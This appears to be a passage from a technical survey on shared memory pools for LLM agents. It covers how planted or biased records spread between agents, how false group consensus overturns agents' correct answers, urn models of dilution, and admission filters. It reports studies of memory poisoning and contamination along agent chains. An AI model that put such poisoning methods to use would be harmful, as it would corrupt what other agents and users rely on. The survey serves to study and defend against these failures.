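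These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that agents did about as well with corrupted summaries as with intact ones. If agents mostly ignore summaries, bad ones shouldn't hurt much. The amount of text may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues put all the notes into the prompt, which makes them harder to ignore than a few retrieved summaries.

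The lesson about raw records probably applies to a shared pool too, because rewriting does the damage regardless of who reads the result. Updates from several agents to one set of notes are also likely to mix more kinds of task, and in the single-agent tests, mixed batches spoiled the notes faster than batches of one kind.

### When copies look like agreement

Copies of one claim can pass for separate sources, which makes the claim look more certain than it is. Suppose a yes-or-no question has no obvious answer and each record is right 70% of the time. If three agents worked independently and all wrote "yes", the chance that "yes" is correct is

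0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

If two of the three records are copies of the third, the chance is still 0.70. A reader can't tell from the texts alone which of the two figures applies.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents' memory and tools make this confusion likely. A system may store an early error as an assumption and later retrieve it as apparent confirmation. They compare this to an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier choices until the number of followers is almost no guide to the evidence. Their position paper does not measure the effect, but related experiments cover parts of the path from one agent to another.

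Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how planted content moves along a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Over 100 runs without outside checks, contamination rose from 40% to 75% by the final output, even though the last agent was nominally a validator. If the 40% refers to the first agent's output and no agent cleaned up a contaminated output, about a quarter of the clean outputs became contaminated at each handoff. Checking every handoff against reference outputs blocked the spread completely, but the references dated from before the contamination, and an ordinary system would rarely have such a clean copy.

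Each agent in this chain passes its work directly to the next. The result therefore supports the claim that agents adopt what other agents write, but it doesn't test whether a retriever would find the record.

Wang also found that some kinds of content persisted much more than others. In ten-turn conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, planted preferences and instructions still shaped every answer at the end, while the model rejected a false claim about a well-known fact at every turn. Two Qwen coding models kept the false facts as well. Each condition had only ten runs, but the pattern is plausible, because a model can check a claim about a capital city against what it learned in training, whereas nothing in its training contradicts a standing preference for one programming language. Slanted preferences may therefore spread further than factual errors. Liu's slants spread much less well in the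 experiments on length and authority markers, perhaps because the stored examples only illustrated them and never stated them as instructions.

### From a group's claim to one agent's memory

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a memory pool by studying how a false consensus enters an agent's memory. The researchers call this the Mandela effect, after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They asked an agent 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone, then asked again in a group whose other members all argued for the same wrong answer. In another version, a summary of the conversation was stored in memory, and the agent later answered alone with only that summary available. The main measure was the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

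Averaged over the 13 models tested, that share was 50% during the conversation and 39% when the agent relied on the summary. The summary therefore weakened the effect of the false consensus but preserved most of it. Results varied widely by model. The share fell from 27% to 3% for GPT-5 and only from 53% to 49% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it rose from 62% to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B, which found the summary more persuasive than the group. The rise might have occurred because a summary can drop weak arguments and keep the conclusion, but the study didn't test this.

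These figures come from groups without assigned roles. Xu and colleagues also ran groups in which agents played roles, such as posing as an authority or supplying invented details. The study reports a fall for GPT-5 from 31% to 1.7% in those groups, but the 1.7% can't be right as it stands. GPT-5 answered 17.6% of the questions wrong on its own, so if it had lost only 1.7% of its correct answers, its error rate would have been at most 19%. The paper lists 39.3% for the same condition. The results for several other models have a similar mismatch in the role-playing condition with memory, so the results for that condition are best left aside.

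Larger groups flipped more of the agent's correct answers, up to a point. In the groups without roles, about 37% of correct answers flipped with one other agent and 56% with seven, after which the share levelled off. With assigned roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then reversed. In groups of nine or more, the agent made fewer mistakes than it usually did alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model treats so much coordinated agreement as a warning sign, and an instruction to examine the group's motives and credibility did reduce the effect. For GPT-4o in the groups without roles, the instruction cut the share of flipped answers from 46% to 27%.

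In a shared pool, an agent may never see such a crowd, only a few records or one summary without the signs of coordination. The experiment also covers only one summary and one reader, and its false consensus comes from agents instructed to mislead. It shows that a group's agreement can persist in a written record, but it doesn't trace that record to a second agent or back into the pool.

Agents use what other models have written. Gao and Zhang filled pools with scored exchanges from agents running on three different models, and agents that retrieved these records gave better answers than agents without memory. The size of the gain varied and didn't always follow the pattern for records from the agent's own model. The experiment tested only records that had passed the scorer, and it didn't separate the effect of an agent's own records from the effect of other agents' records. It shows that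 useful material passes from one model to another, but it is still only an inference that faults pass as easily.

### Consolidating before sharing

One way to limit the number of copies is to consolidate each agent's experience before it reaches the shared pool. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called ShareMem, in which each user's agent first merges new experience into its own memory. Only the resulting changes go to a shared manager, a language model that decides whether to add, replace or remove something in the pool.

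Hu and colleagues compared local consolidation before writing to the shared pool with two alternatives, writing to the pool straight from raw sessions and keeping a pool that only grows. They used MemoryCode, a benchmark in which agents must remember a user's coding instructions over many sessions. Local consolidation scored an average of 69.3 out of 100 over three sets of conversations, against about 65.6 for direct writing and 65.7 for the growing pool. It left 40, 17 and 1 shared entries in the three sets, while direct writing left 67 to 82 and the growing pool held more than 460 each time.

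These scores are weak evidence that a smaller pool protects against echo chambers. A smaller pool could help, because there are only five places for retrieved entries and near-duplicates can fill most of them. But the highest score, 71.7, came from the set with a single shared entry, and one entry could hardly have produced the gain. The researchers also rebuilt the agents' local memories for each run of the two-stage method, so some of the difference probably came from those memories.

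The result also seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that adding notes did less damage than rewriting them. The difference may lie in how the agents read their memory. Zhang's agents saw all their notes, so an extra copy did little harm, while agents in ShareMem saw only five entries, so each duplicate took the place of a different entry. A pool that agents search by similarity is more like ShareMem in this respect. It would benefit from fewer copies, but rewriting could still introduce errors. Keeping the raw records and removing duplicates only from the retrieved list might avoid both problems, though neither study tried that combination.

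Tidying up memory records doesn't correct for poor experience. On Mind2Web, a set of web navigation tasks, Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with runs by the agents themselves. The success rate per step fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and by 1.5 points with local memory, which roughly cancelled the 4.1-point advantage that sharing had with human demonstrations. In this test, the shared records usually came from the same website as the new task and the local ones never did, so the agents had more reason to follow the shared records, whether or not they were right. The result therefore doesn't show that local memory is more robust to errors in general.

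The researchers also tried a version in which agents could retrieve other users' preferences. When the system ranked preferences by similarity alone, fewer than two of the ten it retrieved belonged to the user the agent was serving. Reserving seven of the ten places for that user improved the results, but agents still sometimes acted on another user's preferences, even though every entry was labeled with its owner and the agents had been instructed not to do this.

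## Whether new data dilutes old bias

Write-back can fill a pool with copies of early mistakes, but agents also add sound answers as they work. Gao and Zhang started a pool with three quarters of its records biased. They report that it recovered, and they attribute this partly to dilution, as new records reduced the biased share. How much adding records can dilute bias on its own depends on how often new answers repeat the old faults and which records the retriever picks. Simple models can show how much each factor matters, though their numbers are illustrative and not measured from a real pool.

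### When every new record is clean

A hypothetical pool starts with 100 records, 75 of them biased, and agents add only clean records to it. An agent retrieves three records at random and follows the majority. The chance that most of the three are biased is again 3x²(1 − x) + x³, where x is now the biased share of the pool.

| Clean records added | Biased share of the pool | Most of the three are biased | At least one of the three is biased |
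|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 84% | 98% |
| 25 | 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 75 | 43% | 39% | 81% |
| 100 | 38% | 32% | 76% |

Doubling the pool with clean records halves the biased share and cuts the chance of a biased majority by more than half. Each further record then helps less because it is a smaller part of a larger pool. Lowering the chance of a biased majority to 10% takes about 280 clean records, and lowering it to 1% takes about 1,170.

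The last column matters more if one bad record is enough to mislead an agent. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a single planted document misled research agents nearly as often as five did. For such agents, doubling this pool would lower the risk only from 98% to 76%. But an ordinary mistake probably does less harm than a planted document. In Liu's mixtures of slanted and clean records, the effect on answers fell roughly in line with the slanted share, which fits gradual dilution better.

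A more direct test would keep the wrong records the same and vary the number of correct ones. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) compares agents with and without harmless earlier memories, but it measures whether the agents store a planted record rather than how they answer, and the effect was mixed.

### When new records inherit the bias

Agents that retrieve biased records will write some biased answers, so not every arrival is clean. Suppose an agent draws one record at random, and a biased record passes on its bias with probability a. A new record is then biased with probability ax. In a pool of N records, adding one changes the expected share by about

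(ax − x)/N = −(1 − a)x/N,

and summing these small changes gives

x = x₀ (N/N₀)^−(1 − a),

where x₀ and N₀ are the biased share and the pool size at the start.

Mathematicians call this an urn model. At each step, an urn gains one black or white ball, and the probability of each color depends on the current mix. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews these models. The expected share of black balls rises when the probability of adding a black ball is higher than their current share, and falls when it is lower. Since ax is smaller than x whenever a is below 1, the biased share falls on average, and a determines how fast.

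To halve the biased share, the pool must double at a = 0, grow fourfold at a = 0.5, and grow 32-fold at a = 0.8. At a = 0.8, the pool of 100 records has to reach 3,200. By then about 1,200 records are biased, up from 75, so anyone counting them would think the problem was getting much worse, even though the share had halved.

The value of a probably varies a lot between models. When Xu and colleagues stored a summary of a false consensus, it overturned 3% of GPT-5's correct answers and 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's. If these were values of a, the pool would have to slightly more than double to halve the bias with GPT-5, and grow roughly a hundredfold with the Llama model. The comparison is loose because those agents read a summary of a unanimous group and wrote nothing back.

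Agents also make mistakes that they didn't copy from anywhere. If they produce fresh bias at a rate e, a new record is biased with probability e + ax. The share stops moving when e + ax = x, so it approaches

e / (1 − a)

and not zero. With e = 0.05 and a = 0.8, this limit is 25%. A pool that starts at 75% falls toward 25%, and a pool that starts clean climbs toward it. Copying has turned a 5% error rate into a 25% one, and more data of the same kind won't bring it lower.

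### The Pólya urn

At a = 1, new records are biased exactly as often as old ones, so the biased share doesn't fall on average. This is the Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. As Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the mix of colours settles at a proportion that differs from run to run. That proportion follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour.

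For a pool with 75 biased and 25 clean seed records, the final share of biased records averages 75% and lands between about 66% and 83% in 95% of runs. With only three biased seeds and one clean one, the average is still 75%, but the final share varies much more, and biased records end up in the minority in one run out of eight. Gao and Zhang say that their pool can start from 100 records or even from one, so the number of seeds is a design choice. The tenth record changes the mix far more than the thousandth does, so the first few additions have a large influence on the final share, an effect economists call lock-in.

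Even a slight departure from perfect copying changes the mix a pool ends up with, but a proof that the pool eventually recovers is of little use without a rate. Pemantle considers an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour after each draw. Each colour's share always tends to one half, whatever the starting mix. But the distance from one half shrinks only as the urn's size to the power −2/1001, so the urn must grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to halve that distance.

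### What a filter changes

Many systems don't store every answer. Suppose a filter admits biased answers at r times the rate at which it admits clean ones. If a fraction p of the candidates are biased, the biased fraction of what gets in is

rp / (rp + 1 − p).

Franchini proposes this rule for a memory that holds correct and erroneous items. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the rule gives 43%. Replacing p with ax combines the filter with inheritance. The table shows how many times larger the pool must become to halve a biased share of 75%.

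| Inheritance a | No filter | Filter admits biased answers half as often (r = 0.5) | Filter admits biased answers twice as often (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 4.2 | Never: stays at 75% |
| 1 | No fall on average | 10 | Never: rises toward 100% |

Even a mediocre filter helps a lot when inheritance is strong. It makes no difference at a = 0, because there are no biased candidates to reject. The growth factors count only admitted records, and the pool grows more slowly when a filter rejects answers, so the filter reduces the number of completed tasks needed by less than the table suggests.

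A filter that admits biased answers more readily, perhaps because they are longer or sound more confident, can cancel dilution. At a = 0.8 and a biased share of 75%, 60% of the candidates are biased, but a filter with r = 2 raises the biased share of admissions back to 75%. The biased share of a nearly clean pool would rise to the same level, because a small amount of bias grows whenever r times a is greater than 1.

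At a = 1, any lasting preference decides the outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) uses urns to study a similar loop in crime data. In the version Franchini analyses, patrols go to an area in proportion to its recorded incidents, and whatever they discover there adds to the record. If patrols are even slightly more likely to discover an incident in one area than in the other, that area's share of the record tends toward 100%.

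A filter with r near one half is plausible. Zhang and Li (*ConsistencyGate*, 2026) tested a filter that has a language model rate several times how well a source text supports a new fact, and stores the fact if the average rating is high enough. Half of the test facts contained planted errors. With Qwen2.5-32B, the results on two sets of real conversations imply an r of about 0.52 and 0.58.

The filter did far better on short synthetic texts, where contamination fell below 3% by turn 90. When the agent stored everything, contamination stayed at 50% for 100 turns. That share did not grow, although Zhang and Li describe errors as compounding over a long run. The errors arrived at a fixed rate the researchers set, so the test can't measure whether new records inherit errors from old ones. It does confirm that adding records doesn't dilute contamination when the new records are as bad as the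 old ones. Xiong and colleagues even found that agents storing everything could do worse than agents with a small fixed memory.

### New data on other topics

Retrievers usually rank records by similarity to the query rather than picking them at random. Suppose all 100 seed records are limericks, 75 of them biased, and agents add 900 clean travel plans. The biased share of the pool drops from 75% to 7.5%. If the retriever picked three records at random, the chance that most of them were biased would be under 2%. But a search for limericks still draws from the same 100 records, so the bias is as strong as before for those queries.

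The effect of old bias therefore depends on the biased share among the records near a query, which falls only when new records on the same topic arrive. For example, two topics might each start with 40 seed records, 30 of them biased. Agents then add 100 clean records, 90 on the popular topic and 10 on the rare one. The overall biased share falls from 75% to 33%, but it is 23% for the popular topic and 60% for the rare one. If an agent draws three records at random from the relevant topic, the chance that most are biased is 14% for the popular topic and 65% for the rare one. An average over the whole pool would hide this difference, and agents also have fewer other records to compare with on the rare topic.

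New records on the right topic still have to rank high enough for agents to retrieve them. Copies of an old answer can push them below the retrieval cutoff, as in MEchoBench. A clean record just below the cutoff improves the local share but doesn't change what any agent reads.

Gao and Zhang's experiment shows how much the mix of topics can matter. Their nine agents normally used three separate pools, one each for poetry, logic problems and plans. They also built an integrated pool with records from all nine agents. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o with three retrieved records. The score measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer, and higher is better.

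| Agent's task | No memory | Domain pool | Integrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Classical Chinese poem | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Puzzle | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pun | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Riddle | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Fitness plan | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Study plan | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Travel plan | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Merging the pools removed almost all of the gain for limericks, and four agents did worse than with no memory. The experiment bears on relevance and didn't test bias, since neither pool started out biased, but it suggests that a larger pool isn't always better.

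The result is also slightly puzzling. A retriever that picked the most similar records should have found the same limericks in the larger pool, so adding records on other topics should have done no harm. Either the search returned worse matches or the pool no longer held the same records. The second is possible because the integrated pool had its own scoring rubric, which covers qualities such as accuracy and completeness but not the rhyme scheme and metre that the poetry rubric rewards.

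The test data probably contributes to the limerick gap too. Two of Gao and Zhang's example limericks, one about a mirror and one about a star, share three of their five lines. An agent that retrieves almost any limerick from such a set can copy much of the expected answer, which it couldn't do from a travel plan.

In a fact-checking example from *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), GPT-4o misjudged a claim after reading one misleading document. It made the same mistake when it also received supporting documents that weren't about that claim. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates that adding documents may not correct an error if they don't address the claim.

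### Gradual dilution and tipping points

Bias changes gradually in the inheritance model because each agent copies a single record. Suppose instead that each agent follows the majority of three random records and the system stores its answer. If x is the biased share of records, a new record is biased with probability 3x² − 2x³. That probability is 84% when the share is 75%, so the share rises, and 35% when the share is 40%, so the share falls. Franchini shows that the share heads toward 100% when it is above one half and toward zero when it is below.

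The pool with 75 biased records in 100 needs 50 clean records from outside to bring its biased share down to the 50% threshold. If someone adds 40, the share drops to 54%, and the agents' own write-back tends to push it up again. If someone adds 60, it drops to 47%, and write-back tends to keep lowering it. Chance can still move a pool across the threshold when the share is this close to 50%.

Agents that sometimes ignore their records can remove the tipping point. Let a fraction c of new records be clean regardless of what is in the pool, either because an agent worked out the answer itself or because someone supplied a checked one. The rest follow the majority of three. A biased share can then sustain itself only where

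(1 − c)(3x² − 2x³) = x,

and this has no solution above zero once c exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. At c = 5%, a pool that starts at 75% climbs toward 94%, while one that starts below about 56% tends to clear. Just above 11%, every pool clears in the end, but one that starts at 75% or higher stays near 75% for a very long time.

Thresholds also appear in groups of agents that have no shared memory. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli randomly paired agents from groups of 24 or 48 and had each agent choose one of two names. Agents gained points when their choices matched and lost points when they didn't, and each remembered only its own last three to five encounters.

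Once a whole group was using one name, the researchers introduced committed agents that always used the other. The whole group switched if there were enough of these agents, and otherwise settled into a mixture of the two names. The number needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. With Llama-3.1-70B, the group abandoned one of the names even without committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) later found that the share needed also varies with group size, but levels off in large enough groups.

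These percentages don't apply to a shared pool, mainly because the agents in the naming game forget. Five encounters replace everything in an agent's five-item memory, whereas adding five clean records lowers the biased share of the pool of 100 only from 75% to 71%. A pool that keeps all its records should therefore change more slowly than these groups did. The game also rewards agreement, so it makes sense to adopt a partner's choice, while an agent answering a factual question gains nothing by matching a wrong record. A shared pool could still have a tipping point if its agents follow the majority of the records they retrieve.

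Popularity doesn't always protect a weak answer, at least among people. Franchini reviews experiments by van de Rijt in which about 3,500 participants answered seven questions after seeing inflated counts for one of the answers. An answer that people found less appealing could lose this head start, because its popularity attracted some followers but too few to maintain its share. Similarly, a biased pool can recover even though its agents imitate it, as long as new answers are biased less often than the records they draw on.

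## Scoring exchanges before they enter the pool

A system can make new records less biased than old ones by rejecting bad answers before it stores them. In Gao and Zhang's design, the scorer, which they also call a dialogue moderator, does this.

### How the scorer reaches a grade

Gao and Zhang prepared the grading criteria before any agent began work. They asked a language model several times for criteria suited to a domain such as poetry or planning. The model then compared its drafts and merged the most reasonable criteria into one rubric, which people reviewed. Gao and Zhang assume, without testing this, that a model applies criteria better when it has designed them.

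When an agent finishes a task, GPT-4o reads the exchange alongside the rubric and gives each criterion a range, such as 3 to 6, instead of a single number. If Lᵢ and Hᵢ are the low and high scores for criterion i, the final score is

S = ½ (Σ Lᵢ + Σ Hᵢ),

and the exchange enters the pool if S is above 81 out of 100.

The planning rubric has five groups of 20 points each. A decent travel plan might receive these hypothetical grades:

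| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity and detail | 15 | 18 |
| Feasibility | 17 | 19 |
| Coverage of everything the goal requires | 14 | 18 |
| Fit with the user's needs | 14 | 18 |
| Clarity of the plan and its reasons | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 76 | 92 |

The plan's score is the midpoint of 76 and 92, which is 84, so it enters the pool. A plan that costs three times the user's budget could also enter. If it gets only 2 to 6 for feasibility but 19 to 20 in each of the other groups, it totals 78 to 86 and scores 82. Because the formula adds the groups together, good writing can make up for a fatal flaw. The rubric for logic problems makes this even easier, since factual correctness counts for 10 points and creativity for 30, so a clever wrong answer to a riddle could score 90.

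The width of the ranges also has no effect on the score. Totals of 82 and 86 give a score of 84, and so do totals of 68 and 100, although the wider range suggests much greater uncertainty. The scoring prompt has GPT-4o do the addition itself, so an arithmetic error could also change the outcome of a borderline case.

Gao and Zhang took the threshold of 81 from the scorer's average output across their dataset and used it in every experiment. Its advantage is that they didn't choose it to improve their test results. But an average isn't a standard of quality, since a scorer that gave higher scores would have produced a higher threshold for the same answers.

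### A rubric that no poem can pass

The three poetry agents share one rubric with eleven criteria. Three 10-point criteria each apply to a different form: five-syllable lines for the Chinese poem, an AABBA rhyme scheme for the limerick, and division into quatrains and a couplet (or an octave and a sestet) for the sonnet. If the rubric is applied literally, even a perfect poem loses the 20 points assigned to the other two forms and scores at most 80. The threshold is 81, so no poem could enter the pool.

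Yet the pool grew, so GPT-4o must have either given points for criteria that didn't apply or graded some poems out of a smaller total. Gao and Zhang don't say which, so the standard a poem had to meet is unknown.

The score needed to enter the pool was apparently not very high. The record about the mirror and the clock, which the retriever returned for the sonnet query, contains an answer in plain prose. Prose should get no points for five-syllable lines, limerick rhyme or sonnet structure, which leaves at most 70 points. The record may have entered the pool because the scorer grades the prompt together with the answer, and this prompt included a retrieved limerick. If the limerick got points that the prose couldn't, then retrieving a good example can help a weak answer enter the pool.

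Gao and Zhang's biased pool is an easy test for the scorer, because the scorer itself had given the bad records their low marks and could therefore already detect their faults. Gao and Zhang also don't report a run without the scorer, so readers can't tell how much of the recovery it caused.

### Four admission rules compared

Xiong and colleagues ran the comparison that Gao and Zhang's experiment lacks, though with single agents and private memories. They tested each agent under four rules, starting from the same small memory each time. The agent could store nothing new, store everything, store what a language model approved, or store only what matched a known correct answer. The researchers call the last rule human evaluation, but they simulated it with those known answers. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

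| Agent | Fixed memory | Store everything | Model-judged | Matches the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital database queries | 16.9% (100) | 13.0% (2,411) | 31.4% (1,881) | 38.9% (1,012) |
| Driving | 40.5% (180) | 32.5% (2,125) | 37.0% (1,161) | 50.9% (1,178) |
| Network attacks | 60.3% (100) | 60.0% (1,300) | 60.7% (1,083) | 63.3% (860) |

For every agent, the largest memory gave the lowest score. The network agent's score fell by a negligible three tasks out of 1,200, but the driving agent's fell by eight percentage points. The hospital agent ended up with 24 times as many records as it started with and did worse than if it had stored nothing. Its memory began with correct examples, but it got only about 310 of its 2,392 tasks right and stored everything, so roughly five records in six ended up wrong.

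The driving agent provides the clearest evidence that selection matters more than volume. Its model-judged and answer-checked memories were almost the same size, but its success rates with them were 14 points apart. With the model-judged memory, the agent even did worse than with the 180 original records alone.

Model judging nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy, but it barely helped the network agent and made the driving agent worse. The memory sizes allow a rough check on the judges' accuracy. With model judging, the hospital agent got about 750 tasks right but added 1,781 records, so at least 58% of the additions were wrong, even if every correct answer was admitted. By the same calculation, at least about a quarter of the additions were wrong for each of the other two agents.

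Oddly, the agent with so many wrong additions gained the most. Its "judge" was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, not a separate grader. That signal screens out runs that stalled or crashed, and code that runs to the end may be a better example than broken code even when its answer is wrong. Xiong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The driving agent did have a separate judge, but the judge's standard was looser than the test's. It was instructed to accept any path that headed broadly toward the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. The test also required a path to stay close to the one in the reference data. A judge can therefore follow its instructions and still admit records that make the agent worse at its actual task.

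These judges ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, and a current model would probably catch more errors. But the best results came from checking against known answers. A working system rarely has those, and when it does, it can often return them directly.

Even a reliable verdict on the outcome may not be enough when the memory stores lessons instead of whole exchanges. If a run of thirty actions succeeds, the verdict doesn't show which actions mattered, so a model that extracts a lesson has to guess. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of the failures to a memory item the agent had followed. In the largest group, a fifth of all the failures, the item itself was wrong.

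### Checking a record against its source

Many gates estimate how useful a record will be, which is a different question from whether it is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe a gate of this kind called A-MAC. It adds up weighted scores for likely usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. Its novelty score for a new record m is

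N(m) = 1 − max cos(m, m′),

where m′ runs over the stored records and cos compares embeddings.

Zhang and Li explain why such scores fail to catch claims that are false but plausible. Suppose a source text gives 2012 as the year Alice graduated, and an agent tries to store 2015. The false record is just as relevant and recent as the true one. If the true record is already in memory, the false one even scores slightly higher for novelty, because repeating the true one scores zero.

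A-MAC includes a support score, so Zhang and Li are not quite fair in describing it as scoring only usefulness. But that score measures only how many words a record shares, in order, with an earlier turn of the conversation. The record "Alice graduated from MIT in 2015" gets only the year wrong, so it shares five of its six words with the true sentence and scores 0.83 instead of 1. If A-MAC's five scores had equal weight, that error would lower the total by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

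In Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate, released in July 2026, a language model instead rates how well the source supports a new fact, without using outside knowledge. It does this five times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate stores the fact if the ratings average at least 0.7. Going from one rating to ten improved precision by only one or two points for two of the four models tested and hardly at all for the others, so most of the benefit seems to come from reading the source.

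The table shows the share of false facts among those stored, with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. Half of the candidates in each test were false.

| Test | Store everything | Reject at random | ConsistencyGate | True facts kept by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long personal conversations | 50% | 47.7% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter conversations about personal details | 50% | 49.3% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Short synthetic texts | 50% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 100% |

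The gate clearly does better than rejecting facts at random, and stronger judges improve the results further. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of false facts fell to 19.0% in the long conversations and 32.1% in the shorter ones. Zhang and Li treat the synthetic result as an upper limit because some of the false facts in that test contain an added clause that openly contradicts them. The tests on real conversations are small, with only 50 and 41 pairs of true and false facts.

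In the long conversations, the gate with Qwen also rejected 42% of the true facts, often because the evidence was indirect or spread over many turns. This is a problem for a biased pool, because it leaves fewer true records to dilute the old ones.

The tests on real conversations have a more serious limitation for shared pools. The gate looked for supporting evidence in the agent's memory, where Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts. In a pool that starts out biased, the same procedure would compare new records with the old mistakes, so it could approve a copy of a mistake as well supported and reject the correction as a contradiction. Nobody has tested this, but it suggests that a gate should check new records against evidence from outside the pool, such as documents or tool outputs. But many exchanges in Gao and Zhang's pool, including limericks and puns, have no source to check.

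Errors that arise naturally are also harder to catch than planted ones. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tested three models as gates on 391 memory records that models had written from conversations. The conversations didn't support 78 of the records. One of these turned a woman's hope of founding a sports academy into a statement that she was building it. Depending on the model and checking method, the gates admitted 59% to 90% of the unsupported records and 84% to 97% of the valid ones.

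The mediocre filter in the earlier example admitted biased answers half as often as clean ones (r = 0.5). The corresponding ratio in Liu and Zhao's tests was much worse, ranging from 0.63 to 0.94, though the comparison is loose because an unsupported record isn't the same as a biased one. If a biased record passes on its bias with probability 0.8, a pool must grow about fourfold to halve a biased share of 75% at r = 0.5, and more than 16-fold at r = 0.9.

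More thorough checking doesn't necessarily help, because each extra check gives the model another chance to doubt a valid record. Liu and Zhao had the models confirm four more details, all true, before admitting a valid record. Gemma-4-31B's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen3-30B's hardly changed.

### Testing what a record does

A system can measure a record's effect instead of judging its content. *SEDM* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) does this for a memory shared by several agents. Before storing a record, the system runs a task with and without it. The admission score is the average change in task reward, minus penalties for extra time and text. In principle, this could catch a record that reads well but misleads agents.

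The original version tested each record only on the task it came from. This is a weak test, because a record that contains the answer to a task will help with that task. With this gate, agents scored 64 on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and 37 on HotpotQA, which has questions that require several steps, compared with 57 and 34 without memory. A fairer comparison is with G-Memory, the system whose retrieval SEDM builds on, which scored 62 and 38. The gate gained two points on FEVER and lost one on HotpotQA, while using less retrieved text.

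A stricter version tests each record on three similar tasks that it didn't come from. On 193 questions about a new conversation, agents that always used the resulting memory succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with 54.4% without memory, a difference of one question. The strict version also admits records that make no difference to the test tasks, so passing shows only that a record did no measured harm there. Since the system needs a way to check whether each test run succeeded, this approach works best where results are easy to check, as with code that has tests.

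### What a gate leaves in place

All of these gates act only on new records, so even a perfect one leaves every biased seed in the pool. In the hypothetical pool with 75 biased records out of 100, suppose that each agent copies one record at random and inherits its bias with probability 0.8. At first, 60% of new answers are biased, and the perfect gate rejects them all. The agents have to complete about 175 tasks to add the 100 clean records that halve the biased share, and a retriever can still find all 75 biased records.

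Recovery can also stall completely. If every record near a query is biased and the agents copy faithfully, they produce no clean answers for the gate to admit, so that part of the pool doesn't change. Raising the admission threshold makes this worse because it also rejects some of the few sound answers. Clean records would have to come from outside or from agents that sometimes work without the pool.

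The experiments by Xiong and colleagues don't test this situation, because the hospital and driving agents began with correct examples. But in the run where the driving agent started with a noisy memory, it stored nothing new, so no admission rule could have prevented its decline.

Warning an agent about old records works less well than removing them from its prompt. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on 300 questions where a stored claim conflicted with evidence supplied alongside the question. The claim misled the model 91.7% of the time when it appeared word for word. Adding labels and instructions about how to use the memory lowered this only to between 82% and 85%, while the rate without any memory was zero. These rates would be lower on ordinary tasks, since every test question was built around a conflict, but they suggest that a bad early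 record can keep influencing agents for as long as they retrieve it.

Gao and Zhang normally put their seed records through the same scorer as later exchanges, and bypassed it only to build the biased pool. Screening the seeds is sensible, but it removes only the faults the scorer can recognize, and a scorer may have the same blind spots as the agents it grades. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* that summaries can carry a slant that a content filter misses. Once such a record is in the pool, stricter screening of new records won't remove it, so someone has to find it and correct or delete it.

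## When the scorer shares the agents' errors

Suppose a language model has learned the wrong year for a treaty. An agent running on that model gives the wrong year, and a scorer running on the same model shares the error and approves the answer. If another agent gives the right year, the scorer may reject it. If it does, the shared memory holds the wrong year with a high score and lacks the correction.

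Asadolahi and colleagues studied how scores distort memory when the scorer shares the agent's errors. They tested single agents that grade their own answers. The problem could be wider in a shared pool, where one scorer may grade every agent's records.

### The Echo Gap

The self-grade bias b is a record's stored score r minus its true usefulness U, which the system never sees. The reuse count n is how often the record later influences an answer. The Echo Gap exists when two things hold among the wrong records (U = 0):

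E[b | U = 0] > 0 and Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0.

In words, wrong records are overrated on average, and the most overrated ones tend to have the most influence.

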